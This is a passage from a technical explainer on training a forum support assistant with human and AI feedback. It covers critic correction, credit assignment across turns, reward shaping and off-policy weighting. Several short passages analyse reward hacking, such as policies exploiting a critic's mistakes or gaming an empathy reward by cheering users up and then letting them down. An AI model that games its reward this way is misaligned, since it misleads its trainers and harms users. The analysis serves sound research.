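An AI critic can also fill the gaps, and the moderator's verdicts can show how far to trust it. Suppose the critic's scores average 0.80 over all 1,000 conversations. On the 50 that the moderator reviewed, chosen at random this time, the critic averages 0.82 and she averages 0.70. The critic therefore scores about 0.12 too high, and the corrected average for the week is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. In general,

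$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(m_i - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the critic's score for conversation $i$, $m_i$ is the moderator's verdict, $N$ is the number of conversations, and $S$ is the set of $n$ conversations she reviewed. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

The result is slightly lower than the moderator's average of 0.70, at 0.68, because the critic's scores suggest that her sample was slightly better than average. The correction can also make the estimate more precise. If her verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 50 has a standard error of 0.042. If the differences between her verdicts and the critic's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.021, the same as for 200 verdicts without a critic. But if the critic's scores vary as much as hers and are unrelated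 to them, the standard error rises to 0.06, and the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the critic.

The same idea can correct the reward for each conversation:

$$\tilde{R}_i = c_i + \frac{z_i}{p_i}(m_i - c_i)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the moderator reviewed conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability that she would. This estimator is "doubly robust", meaning that its average is correct if either the review probabilities or the critic's average scores for each kind of conversation are correct. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) applies estimators of this type to evaluating language models, pairing logs in which the choice of model was not random with a smaller randomised sample.

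The formula can give extreme values, however, when it is used as a training reward. If the critic gives a conversation 0.9, the moderator gives it 0.2, and the chance of review was 5%, the corrected reward is 0.9 − 20 × 0.7 = −13.1. Lowering every score by 0.12 would avoid such extremes, but a constant shift cancels out when training compares replies to the same prompt, so the correction must depend on which replies the critic overrates.

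### A loss that corrects the critic's choices

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the training loss instead. Their main method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on choices between replies without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a reply is

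$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so a reply scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting model. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss for a pair of replies when the evaluator's choice is $z$. The debiased loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\hat{z}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat{z}_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the AI critic's choice and $z$ is a person's choice. The first sum trains on all the critic's choices. The second runs over the pairs that a person also judged. If the person and the critic agree, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it removes the critic's choice and puts the person's in its place.

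The weight $w_i$ is needed when different models wrote the replies in the two datasets. It is large for pairs that are common in the critic's data but rare in the human data, and it is 1 if the same model wrote the replies in both.

For example, the moderator might judge 50 of 1,000 pairs of forum replies, so that each of her choices stands for 20 pairs. In 100 of the 1,000 pairs, one reply is more polite and the other more accurate. The critic always picks the polite reply, but the moderator judges five of these 100 pairs and picks the accurate reply in four. The correction removes 4 × 20 = 80 choices of the polite reply and adds 80 of the accurate one. That leaves 20 choices of the polite reply and 80 of the accurate one, the same ratio as in her verdicts. With only five verdicts, that ratio could be far from her usual preference.

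An accurate critic reduces the number of human verdicts needed. In the theoretical bound of Xia and colleagues, the error from limited human data scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the critic and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human verdicts. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, this part of the bound is as small as it would be with ten times as many human verdicts and no critic. The result requires the human data to cover the kinds of reply in the critic's data, so it does not apply to kinds of reply that people never judged.

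For most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated a poor critic by flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, they used a small Qwen3 model as the critic and a much larger one in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained policy's output beat the starting model's output on film reviews and a reference reply on the other tasks.

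| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, flipped labels | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, flipped labels | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Single-turn dialogue, flipped labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Single-turn dialogue, small model as critic | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On dialogue, the correction closed 92% of the gap between mixed and correct labels when the errors were random flips, but 60% when they came from a real model. The 60% figure is the better guide because real critics have systematic biases, such as a preference for long replies. A second method from the paper, which has the policy write new replies during training, closed about a fifth of the gap in a similar test on summaries.

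The experiments omit an important comparison with a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels, so they do not show that the poor critic's choices were worth using at all. They also do not test conversations of several turns, which Xia and colleagues leave to future work.

A few reliable rewards may help keep training on AI judgements stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies trained for a long time on a language model's judgements began to exploit its mistakes, and that adding occasional rewards based on known answers stabilised training. A moderator's verdicts are less certain than known answers, so they may not work as well.

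### Choosing which conversations to review

If the company can afford only 50 reviews, it may learn more by choosing conversations that the reward model or AI critic is uncertain about. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a stronger AI judge instead of a person. A fast reward model compares two replies and estimates its own uncertainty. If it is above a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that is slower but more accurate.

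A reward model can be unsure because the two replies are about equally good or because they are unlike anything in its training data. A stronger judge may help with unfamiliar replies but can't help much when the replies are about equally good. Xu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty by how far a pair of replies is from the training data. They compared sending the uncertain pairs to the stronger judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The accuracy figures below are for the benchmark RM-Bench.

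| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty was better throughout, although the uncertain pairs took longer to judge. At 26.7%, the whole evaluation took 2,200 seconds, compared with 1,979 for randomly chosen pairs.

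The benefit for the trained policy was less clear. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the fast reward model alone. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods of choosing pairs could easily be chance.

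Xu and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to people but did not test this. A person is slower than a model, so on the forum the verdict would usually arrive too late for the update it was meant for. It could still improve the reward model before the next round of training. The moderator may also find these cases difficult, which would make her verdicts less reliable than usual.

Selecting conversations by the critic's uncertainty also misses its confident mistakes. If the critic assigns high confidence to its preference for padded replies, the program will never send them to the moderator on the basis of uncertainty. The company should therefore use some of her 50 reviews for randomly chosen conversations and record each conversation's probability of being chosen, so that it can weight her verdicts correctly.

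An AI critic can also help the moderator judge the conversations she does read. An early example is CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI presented in 2024. It wrote criticisms of ChatGPT's code to help human reviewers find mistakes. Reviewers caught more problems with its help. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

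On the forum, a similar critic could point out that a reply recommends deleting a folder that contains the user's settings, which the moderator might miss in a long transcript. But if she reads the critic's comments before giving her verdict, she may repeat its mistakes, and its scores will seem more accurate than they are. For the random sample that measures the critic's errors, she should record her verdict before reading the comments. If the comments change her mind, the company can keep both verdicts.

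## Which turn gets the credit when the verdict comes at the end?

When the forum's moderator judges a finished conversation, she gives one number for all four replies. The training program must then work out how much each reply contributed to that verdict. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it would remain even if she read all 1,000 conversations. COACH could assume that a trainer's feedback referred to a moment just before the click, but any turn may have led to a verdict on a whole conversation.

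Suppose the verdict is 1, there are no other rewards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 per turn. The four turns then have these returns:

$$G_1 = 0.9^3 = 0.729, \quad G_2 = 0.9^2 = 0.81, \quad G_3 = 0.9, \quad G_4 = 1$$

The returns depend only on how close each turn is to the end. If the assistant asked the decisive question in the first turn and wrote "Glad that helped!" in the fourth, the farewell has the highest return. With $\gamma = 1$, all four turns have a return of 1, so the question gets the same credit as the farewell.

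Over enough conversations, the policy gradient assigns credit to the turns that affect the verdict. Conversations with the question end in good verdicts more often than those without it, while the wording of the farewell makes no difference, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out. But this averaging takes many verdicts, and the moderator gives only 50 a week. The aim of better credit assignment is to learn the same thing from fewer verdicts.

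### One advantage for the whole conversation

GRPO makes no attempt to separate the turns. For a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, give the advantage of every token in response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four conversations start from the same opening message and get verdicts of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful conversation has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about 0.58, and the failed one has −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73.

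Every token the assistant wrote in the failed conversation gets −1.73. If the assistant asked a sensible question and then told the user to delete the wrong folder, training discourages both equally. When all four conversations begin with the same question, the question isn't discouraged, because the 0.58 it gets in each of the other three cancels the −1.73. But if only the failed conversation contained the question, training on this group makes it less likely.

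Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small difference between the moderator's verdicts count as much as a large one. Verdicts of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same advantages as the original example, 0.58 and −1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantages are 0.25 and −0.75 in the original example but only 0.0025 and −0.0075 when the verdicts are nearly equal.

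On the forum, each real user supplies only one conversation per opening, so GRPO would have no group to compare.

### Forecasting the verdict midway

A value model avoids the need for a group by forecasting the verdict from each point in a single conversation. If the forecast falls sharply after a reply, that reply probably did the damage. The change is the one-step error, also called the temporal-difference error:

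$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the forecast before reply $t$, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the forecast after the user responds. After the last turn there is nothing left to forecast, so $V$ is zero and $r_t$ is the verdict.

The table applies this to the failed conversation, with $\gamma = 1$ and invented forecasts.

| Turn | Assistant's reply | Forecast before the reply | One-step error | Verdict minus forecast | GRPO |
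|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the version | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −1.73 |
| 2 | Says to delete the wrong folder | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.73 |
| 3 | Suggests restarting the computer | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −1.73 |
| 4 | Apologises | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.73 |

The one-step error is negative for the second reply and positive for the question. The errors add up to −0.70, which is the verdict minus the opening forecast, so the value model has divided that shortfall among the turns.

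Subtracting the forecast from the verdict is safer but noisier than using the one-step error. It gives the question an advantage of −0.70 here, and +0.30 whenever the conversation goes on to succeed. If 80% of conversations succeed after the question, the average is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.10. The one-step error gives the same 0.10 from a single conversation, but only if the forecasts are right. If the value model wrongly forecast 0.60 after the question instead of 0.80, the one-step error would be −0.10 every time, and training would discourage a good question. The average of verdict minus forecast would still be 0.10.

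Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, moves between these extremes with a parameter $\lambda$ from 0 to 1:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step error remains. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the verdict minus the forecast at the current turn. The more the developer trusts the value model, the lower they can set $\lambda$.

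### Why value models fell out of use

InstructGPT was trained with a value model, but much later work on reasoning replaced value models with GRPO and similar methods. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the cost and difficulty of training an accurate value model. They trained conventional value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed policy would solve mathematical problems, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger models were hardly more accurate, and the results varied widely with the seed.

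Their explanation is that a conventional value model has to forecast in one pass, without writing any intermediate reasoning. Complexity theory partly supports this, because some value functions need more sequential computation than a single pass allows. But the proof concerns specially constructed problems, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary mathematics.

Qi and colleagues kept the single pass and found several faults in how developers train value models:

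- The output had no limits, so the model could forecast values outside the range of possible rewards. They confined it to that range.
- The training targets included the value model's own earlier forecasts, so it could fit them well and still be wrong about the final reward. They trained it on the final reward itself.
- Programs rescaled the advantages in every batch to a standard size. When the policy is nearly optimal, the remaining advantages are mostly noise, and rescaling turns that noise into large updates. They used the raw advantages.
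- A fixed $\lambda$ almost erases the final reward in long responses. They set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, where $L$ is the response's length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the final one-step error keeps a weight of about 8% at the first token, whatever the length.

They also replaced PPO's limit on updates with one based on the absolute change in a token's probability. On about 40,300 mathematical problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way did better than one trained with Dr. GRPO. The new method sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses. This suggests that the single pass was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. For the forum, needing only one response is at least as important as the gain in accuracy.

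### Value models that write, and training that trusts them

In GenAC, Shan and colleagues instead have the value model reason in writing before it forecasts the outcome on a scale from 0 to 10. They also give it the policy's size and recent success rate. They divide the forecast by 10 to get $\hat{v}$ and train the value model by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (r - \hat{v})^2$, where $r$ is the actual outcome.

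GPT-5 is a strong judge of solutions but was poor at forecasting outcomes. Prompted with the same information, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter value model. The forecast depends on what this particular policy tends to get wrong, so the ability to recognise a correct solution is not enough. For the same reason, a company could not simply use its AI critic as a value model.

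The better forecasts produced a modestly better policy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with a conventional value model and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from two of the six benchmarks. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO, although GenAC needed fewer steps to overtake the other methods.

These methods all still wait for the final reward. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, often do without it. Their "critic" is a value model that shares its parameters with the policy. Their method, AC2, works as follows:

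1. The program takes an old attempt at a proof and cuts it off at a random point.
2. The policy writes 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, a fifth of the maximum length of a full attempt.
3. The value model forecasts the final score from the end of each continuation.
4. The advantage of a continuation is its forecast minus the group's average forecast.

This corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so an inaccurate value model would train the policy on the value model's mistakes. AC2 therefore uses forecasts only for problems where the value model has recently been accurate and the policy has found at least one correct proof. For other problems, it completes the attempts and uses their real scores. It also completes a quarter of the attempts on problems where it uses forecasts, as a check. The value model can read a correct proof when one is available, which makes its forecasts more accurate.

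Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems. On a separate set of proofs, AC2 reached a peak score of 20.6%, against 18.5% for GRPO, and it passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. When the program used the value model on every problem as soon as its average error was low, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% in ten steps, while a similar run with the check on individual problems reached 15.3%. Continuations of 2,000 tokens also did worse, probably because they were too short to give the value model much to evaluate.

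The evidence for this revival comes mainly from mathematics, where no user interrupts the solution. On the forum, the forecast after a reply also depends on what the user writes next. AC2's check is also harder to use there because the policy must attempt the same problem repeatedly, which Wen and colleagues consider its largest limitation. The company could instead measure the value model's accuracy for each type of problem, but a new user may still behave differently from earlier users who reported the same crash.

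### An AI critic that marks the important passages

An AI critic can assign credit more directly, by pointing to the parts of a text that earned the verdict. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, built an early version called RELC. Their critic reads the task, a few examples and the policy's output, and sometimes the final reward as well. It marks good and bad passages, and the program gives each token in them +1 or −1. The reward at token $t$ is

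$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{final}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{critic}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{final}}$ is zero until the last token. Take a film review that praises the visuals in two tokens and calls the story flat in three, in a task that rewards positive reviews. If the final reward is −2 and the weights are 1 and 0.2, the two tokens of praise get 0.2 each, the three of criticism get −0.2 each, and the end of the review gets −2.

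With GPT-2 Large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, RELC produced positive continuations for 59% of negative openings, against 54% for PPO with only the final reward. In a toxicity test, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 2.6% to 0.8%. When the researchers marked random tokens instead, in about the same proportion, the improvement disappeared, so the benefit came from where the critic put its marks. However, the outputs were single short texts by models that are now old, and a passage that looks bad in isolation may be a necessary step in a conversation.

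### Splitting one verdict among the turns

In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to whole conversations. They used recordings from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls averaging 31 minutes. After each call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers gave the language model o3-mini the transcript and one person's rating, and asked it to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances. The shares could be negative but had to add up to the rating.

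A small reward model learned to predict the shares from text alone and was then used to train Llama 2 with PPO. In a second version, o3-mini also received descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expressions. In one call, a speaker asked the listener whether they had finished college. The text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share, while the version with the listener's reactions gave it a negative one.

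Crowd workers compared replies from several models and chose which model they would talk to again. The table shows how often they chose each of four models, for conversations from CANDOR and from SODA, a set of synthetic dialogues not used in training. GELI, an older method, also uses the listener's expressions but needs a hand-written rule to interpret them.

| Policy | CANDOR | SODA |
|---|---|---|
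| Llama 2 without this training | 16.3% | 5.3% |
| Shares from text | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| Shares from text and listener's reactions | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| GELI | 23.3% | 6.3% |

Splitting the verdict helped on CANDOR, but the text-only version didn't help on SODA. GELI did as well or better on this question, though on CANDOR both new versions scored higher than GELI on some others, such as whether the replies made sense. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

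The reward model's shares added up to the listener's rating with a typical error of 5 points, compared with 16 for always guessing the average rating. But an accurate total is limited evidence that the right replies got the credit. In the forum example, the splits 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0.9 both add up to a verdict of 0.9, but one credits only the first reply and the other only the last. The text-only shares were also no higher when the listener looked pleased.

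The Shapley value, from game theory, splits a score by giving each part its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a conversation would score 0.2 with only the question, 0.5 with only the fix and 0.9 with both. The question contributes 0.2 if it comes before the fix and 0.4 if it comes after, so its share is 0.3. The fix contributes 0.5 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.6. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, proposes this method for the tokens or phrases of a single response. It is harder to apply to turns, because removing the question would also change what the user wrote next.

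If the shares add up exactly to the verdict and $\gamma = 1$, splitting the verdict doesn't change any conversation's total reward. A bad split then slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. This holds only if the policy is trained on the sum of the shares over the rest of the conversation. Lee and colleagues trained on each reply's predicted share alone, so an error in the split directly changed what the policy learned to say.

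### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

RELC adds the critic's scores to the final reward, which can change the total and therefore the best policy. Suppose solving the user's problem earns 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an AI critic adds 0.8 for every polite, relevant reply. A two-turn solution and a four-turn solution then have these returns:

| Conversation | Return from solving the problem | Return from the critic's scores | Total |
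|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in two turns | 0.90 | 1.52 | 2.42 |
| Solved in four turns | 0.73 | 2.75 | 3.48 |

The final reward alone favours the quick solution, but the total favours the slow one, even if the critic judged every reply correctly. Longer conversations accumulate more reward, as they would if a constant were added to every turn's score.

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without this side effect. Cao and colleagues trace it to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999, which showed that it can speed up learning without changing the best policy. The developer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that says how promising a state is. The extra reward for a turn is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

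$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential must depend only on the state, and must be zero when the conversation is over. Over a conversation of $n$ turns, the discounted extra rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum depends only on the opening, which the policy doesn't control, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

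If the potentials before the four turns are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra rewards are 0.25, 0.22, 0.01 and −0.90, and their discounted sum is −0.2. The early turns get positive extra rewards immediately, and the negative one on the last turn offsets them.

The same equation can show whether ordinary per-turn scores are a form of potential-based shaping. If they are, every conversation from the same opening must get the same discounted total of extra rewards. In the example above, the critic's scores add 1.52 to one conversation and 2.75 to the other, so no potential could have produced them.

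The forum could have its AI critic estimate how close the user's problem is to a solution, rather than judge whether each reply was good. The program would request this estimate before the first reply and after each user message, and use it as $\Phi$. If the critic overestimated progress because of a long, reassuring reply, that turn would earn an undeserved bonus, but later turns would cancel it out.

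The extra reward changes the return from turn $t$ onward by $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the assistant says at that turn, so it has the same effect as subtracting a forecast. If the potential is the value model's forecast, the original reward plus the extra reward equals the one-step error. This is the basis of Shan and colleagues' argument that value models resist reward hacking better than added process rewards. The argument doesn't hold for training on the one-step error alone, as AC2 does, because the policy then receives the bonus for a reply without the later deduction that cancels it.

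The guarantee also has practical limits. It concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run stops before reaching. Rescaling each turn's rewards separately can prevent a bonus and its later deduction from cancelling out.

### Rewarding progress now and later

*MICA* combines a reward for immediate progress with credit for what happens later. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models for emotional support, where a difficult question may upset someone briefly and help a few turns later. A language model plays the user, and another estimates the user's unmet needs for three kinds of empathy: being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act. These estimates are coordinates $(x, y, z)$, and the user's distance from having every need met is

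$$\phi = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

The reward for a turn is the reduction in distance, $r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$. If the distance goes from 10 to 8, 9, 4 and 3, the rewards are 2, −1, 5 and 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the second turn has a return of −1 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 1, or 4.65. Its immediate reward is the lowest of the four, but it may have helped produce the large improvement that followed.

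The program samples four conversations from each opening and computes two advantages for every turn:

$$A_t^{\text{later}} = \frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad A_t^{\text{now}} = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_t$ is the return from turn $t$. Its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ are computed from the same turn number across the four conversations, because returns vary systematically with position. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the immediate rewards are computed from all turns of all four conversations. The final advantage is the average of the normalized return and the normalized immediate reward. Comparing turns with the same number is only an approximation, since the users may be in very different states by then, but it requires neither a value model nor a growing tree of alternative conversations.

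The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of emotional support over many turns. All the training methods used the same per-turn rewards. GRPO added them into one score for the conversation. The "immediate rewards" method, a version of REINFORCE++, ignored how each turn affected later ones.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
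| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA scored highest with every model, and the differences are large compared with the variation between its three random seeds. Most of the gain over GRPO came from rewarding turns separately for Qwen2.5-7B, but for the other three models, adding later effects contributed about as much as rewarding turns separately. A mixture of the two advantages also did better than either alone in tests with weights from 0 to 1.

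These results show that the policies became better at reducing the distance that a language model estimates for a simulated user. The training environment was adapted from EMPA, so the test closely resembled the training. With the largest model, MICA beat GRPO by only about one point on two separate tests of emotional understanding. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two other language models changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points, but judges that agree with one another can still be wrong about real people.

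Potential-based shaping inspired MICA's reward, but the guarantee doesn't apply. MICA has no separate final reward for the shaping to preserve, and the distance doesn't have to be zero at the end, so the judge's estimates determine the policy's objective. The reward also lacks the factor $\gamma$ in front of the new potential. If one reply lowers the distance from 10 to 8 and the next raises it back to 10, the discounted total with $\gamma = 0.95$ is 2 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.1, although the user is no better off. A policy could repeat this small gain by alternately cheering users up and letting them down.

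Zhang and colleagues say that needing feedback at every turn is a key limitation. The forum's AI critic could supply that feedback, and the distance it gives at the end of a conversation could be checked against the moderator's 50 verdicts. Checking the earlier distances would require her to judge some conversations turn by turn.

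## What changes when feedback arrives in batches, days or weeks later?

If the software company keeps training its forum assistant during the week, some of the moderator's 50 verdicts will be about replies that the current version would rarely write.

Jiang and colleagues call the usual arrangement "batch online". It is a cycle of four steps:

1. Deploy a fixed version of the policy and log its conversations, along with the probability it gave each token.
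2. Collect verdicts on those conversations.
3. Retrain the policy, and usually the reward model, on the whole batch.
4. Test the new version and deploy it.

Later batches come from newer policies, as in online training, but each round of training uses a fixed dataset.

### What goes stale

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's replies. After a single update, the logged replies are out of date because they came from a different policy. How far out of date they are depends on the number and size of the updates, not the number of days. If the company leaves the assistant unchanged all week, the verdicts still apply to the current policy when they arrive.

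The reward model goes out of date because it learned from replies by earlier policies. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the first policy's replies mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable at the high scores that training aims for.

The moderator's standards can also change. In the experiment with the virtual dog, people praised or criticised the same detour depending on how the dog had behaved before. A moderator who has got used to good answers may give 0.7 in June to a reply she would have given 0.8 in March. The company could check for this by including five old conversations in each week's 50 and comparing her new verdicts with her old ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of five has a standard error of 0.07, so detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about a month of checks.

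The right answer can change too. Once the company releases version 6 of its software, old verdicts still favour the fix for version 5.

### Weighting replies from an older policy

A developer can correct for an older policy by weighting its replies. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the current policy, the importance ratio is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \dots \times \rho_T$$

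where $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $\rho_t$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the old policy's. The program multiplies each reply's contribution to the policy gradient by $w$.

Suppose the old policy asked for the user's version 20% of the time and guessed 80% of the time, while the current policy asks 40% of the time and guesses 60%. Each logged question gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each logged guess gets 60/80 = 0.75. If questions earn an average reward of 0.9 and guesses 0.7, the weighted average is 0.2 × 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.78. The current policy would earn the same average, compared with 0.74 for the logged replies without weighting. As with dividing a verdict by the chance of review, weighting cannot make up for replies that the old policy never wrote.

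The ratio can become very large or very small because it is a product over every token. If the current policy makes each token of a 250-token reply 1% more likely, the reply gets a weight of $1.01^{250}$, or about 12, while making each token 1% less likely gives a weight of 0.08. For a conversation with 1,000 tokens of replies, the same 1% increase per token gives a weight of about 21,000.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that the variance of the ratio grows exponentially with length. Each token's ratio averages 1 under the old policy. If it also has a variance of 0.01 at every token, meaning that it typically differs from 1 by 0.1, the variance of the product over $T$ tokens is $1.01^T - 1$, which is about 0.1 for 10 tokens and 11 for 250.

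The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but a few replies can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 49 of the moderator's 50 conversations have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 12, the effective sample size is 61² / 193, or about 19. If the other's weight is 100 instead, the effective sample size is about 2.2, so the company would learn about as much from two fresh verdicts.

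Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stable Asynchrony* while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with replies up to 10 updates old. Although they capped the weights at 8, the effective sample size collapsed. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one that wrote the replies, and both its reward and its accuracy on new problems fell sharply. Based on experiments with a smaller model, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the limit of reliable weighting at an effective sample size of about half the batch.

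### What the remedies give up

Most remedies reduce variance but add some bias. PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the product of the ratios. They also clip the ratio, so a token stops affecting the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction set by its advantage. Shen and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation that is accurate only while the two policies are close.

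Another method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example above, a 250-token reply and a 1,000-token conversation would both get a weight of 1.01, although their true ratios are 12 and 21,000.

VESPO keeps the full product $W$ but replaces it with a weight that fades smoothly when $W$ is large:

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

For replies with a positive advantage, Shen and colleagues use $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$. A reply whose probability hasn't changed ($W = 1$) gets a weight of 1, and a reply that has become twice as likely gets 0.2 instead of 2. VESPO therefore learns little from replies whose probability has changed a lot. When each batch supplied eight successive updates, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best of three other methods. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VESPO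 only tied for first place.

Huang and colleagues instead shrink the update in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its normal value, the update is half as large. This and a better choice of baseline kept training stable with replies up to 128 updates old.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that training could be stable without the ratio but not without a limit on how far the policy moves. Clipping doesn't provide that limit if the program makes only one update per batch of fresh replies, because every ratio is then exactly 1 and clipping never takes effect. Training can collapse as a result.

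These experiments mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a program can score a new reply immediately. The replies are old by the time the model trains on them because the hardware that generates them runs ahead of the hardware that does the training. Verdicts on the forum take a week to arrive, but the policy can stay unchanged until they do and then change in a few small updates.

Another option is to train a reward model on the verdicts and use it to score new replies from the current policy, instead of training the policy on old replies. The policy update then needs no importance ratio to correct for last week's replies, but it depends on a reward model that may itself be out of date.

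### Anthropic's weekly updates

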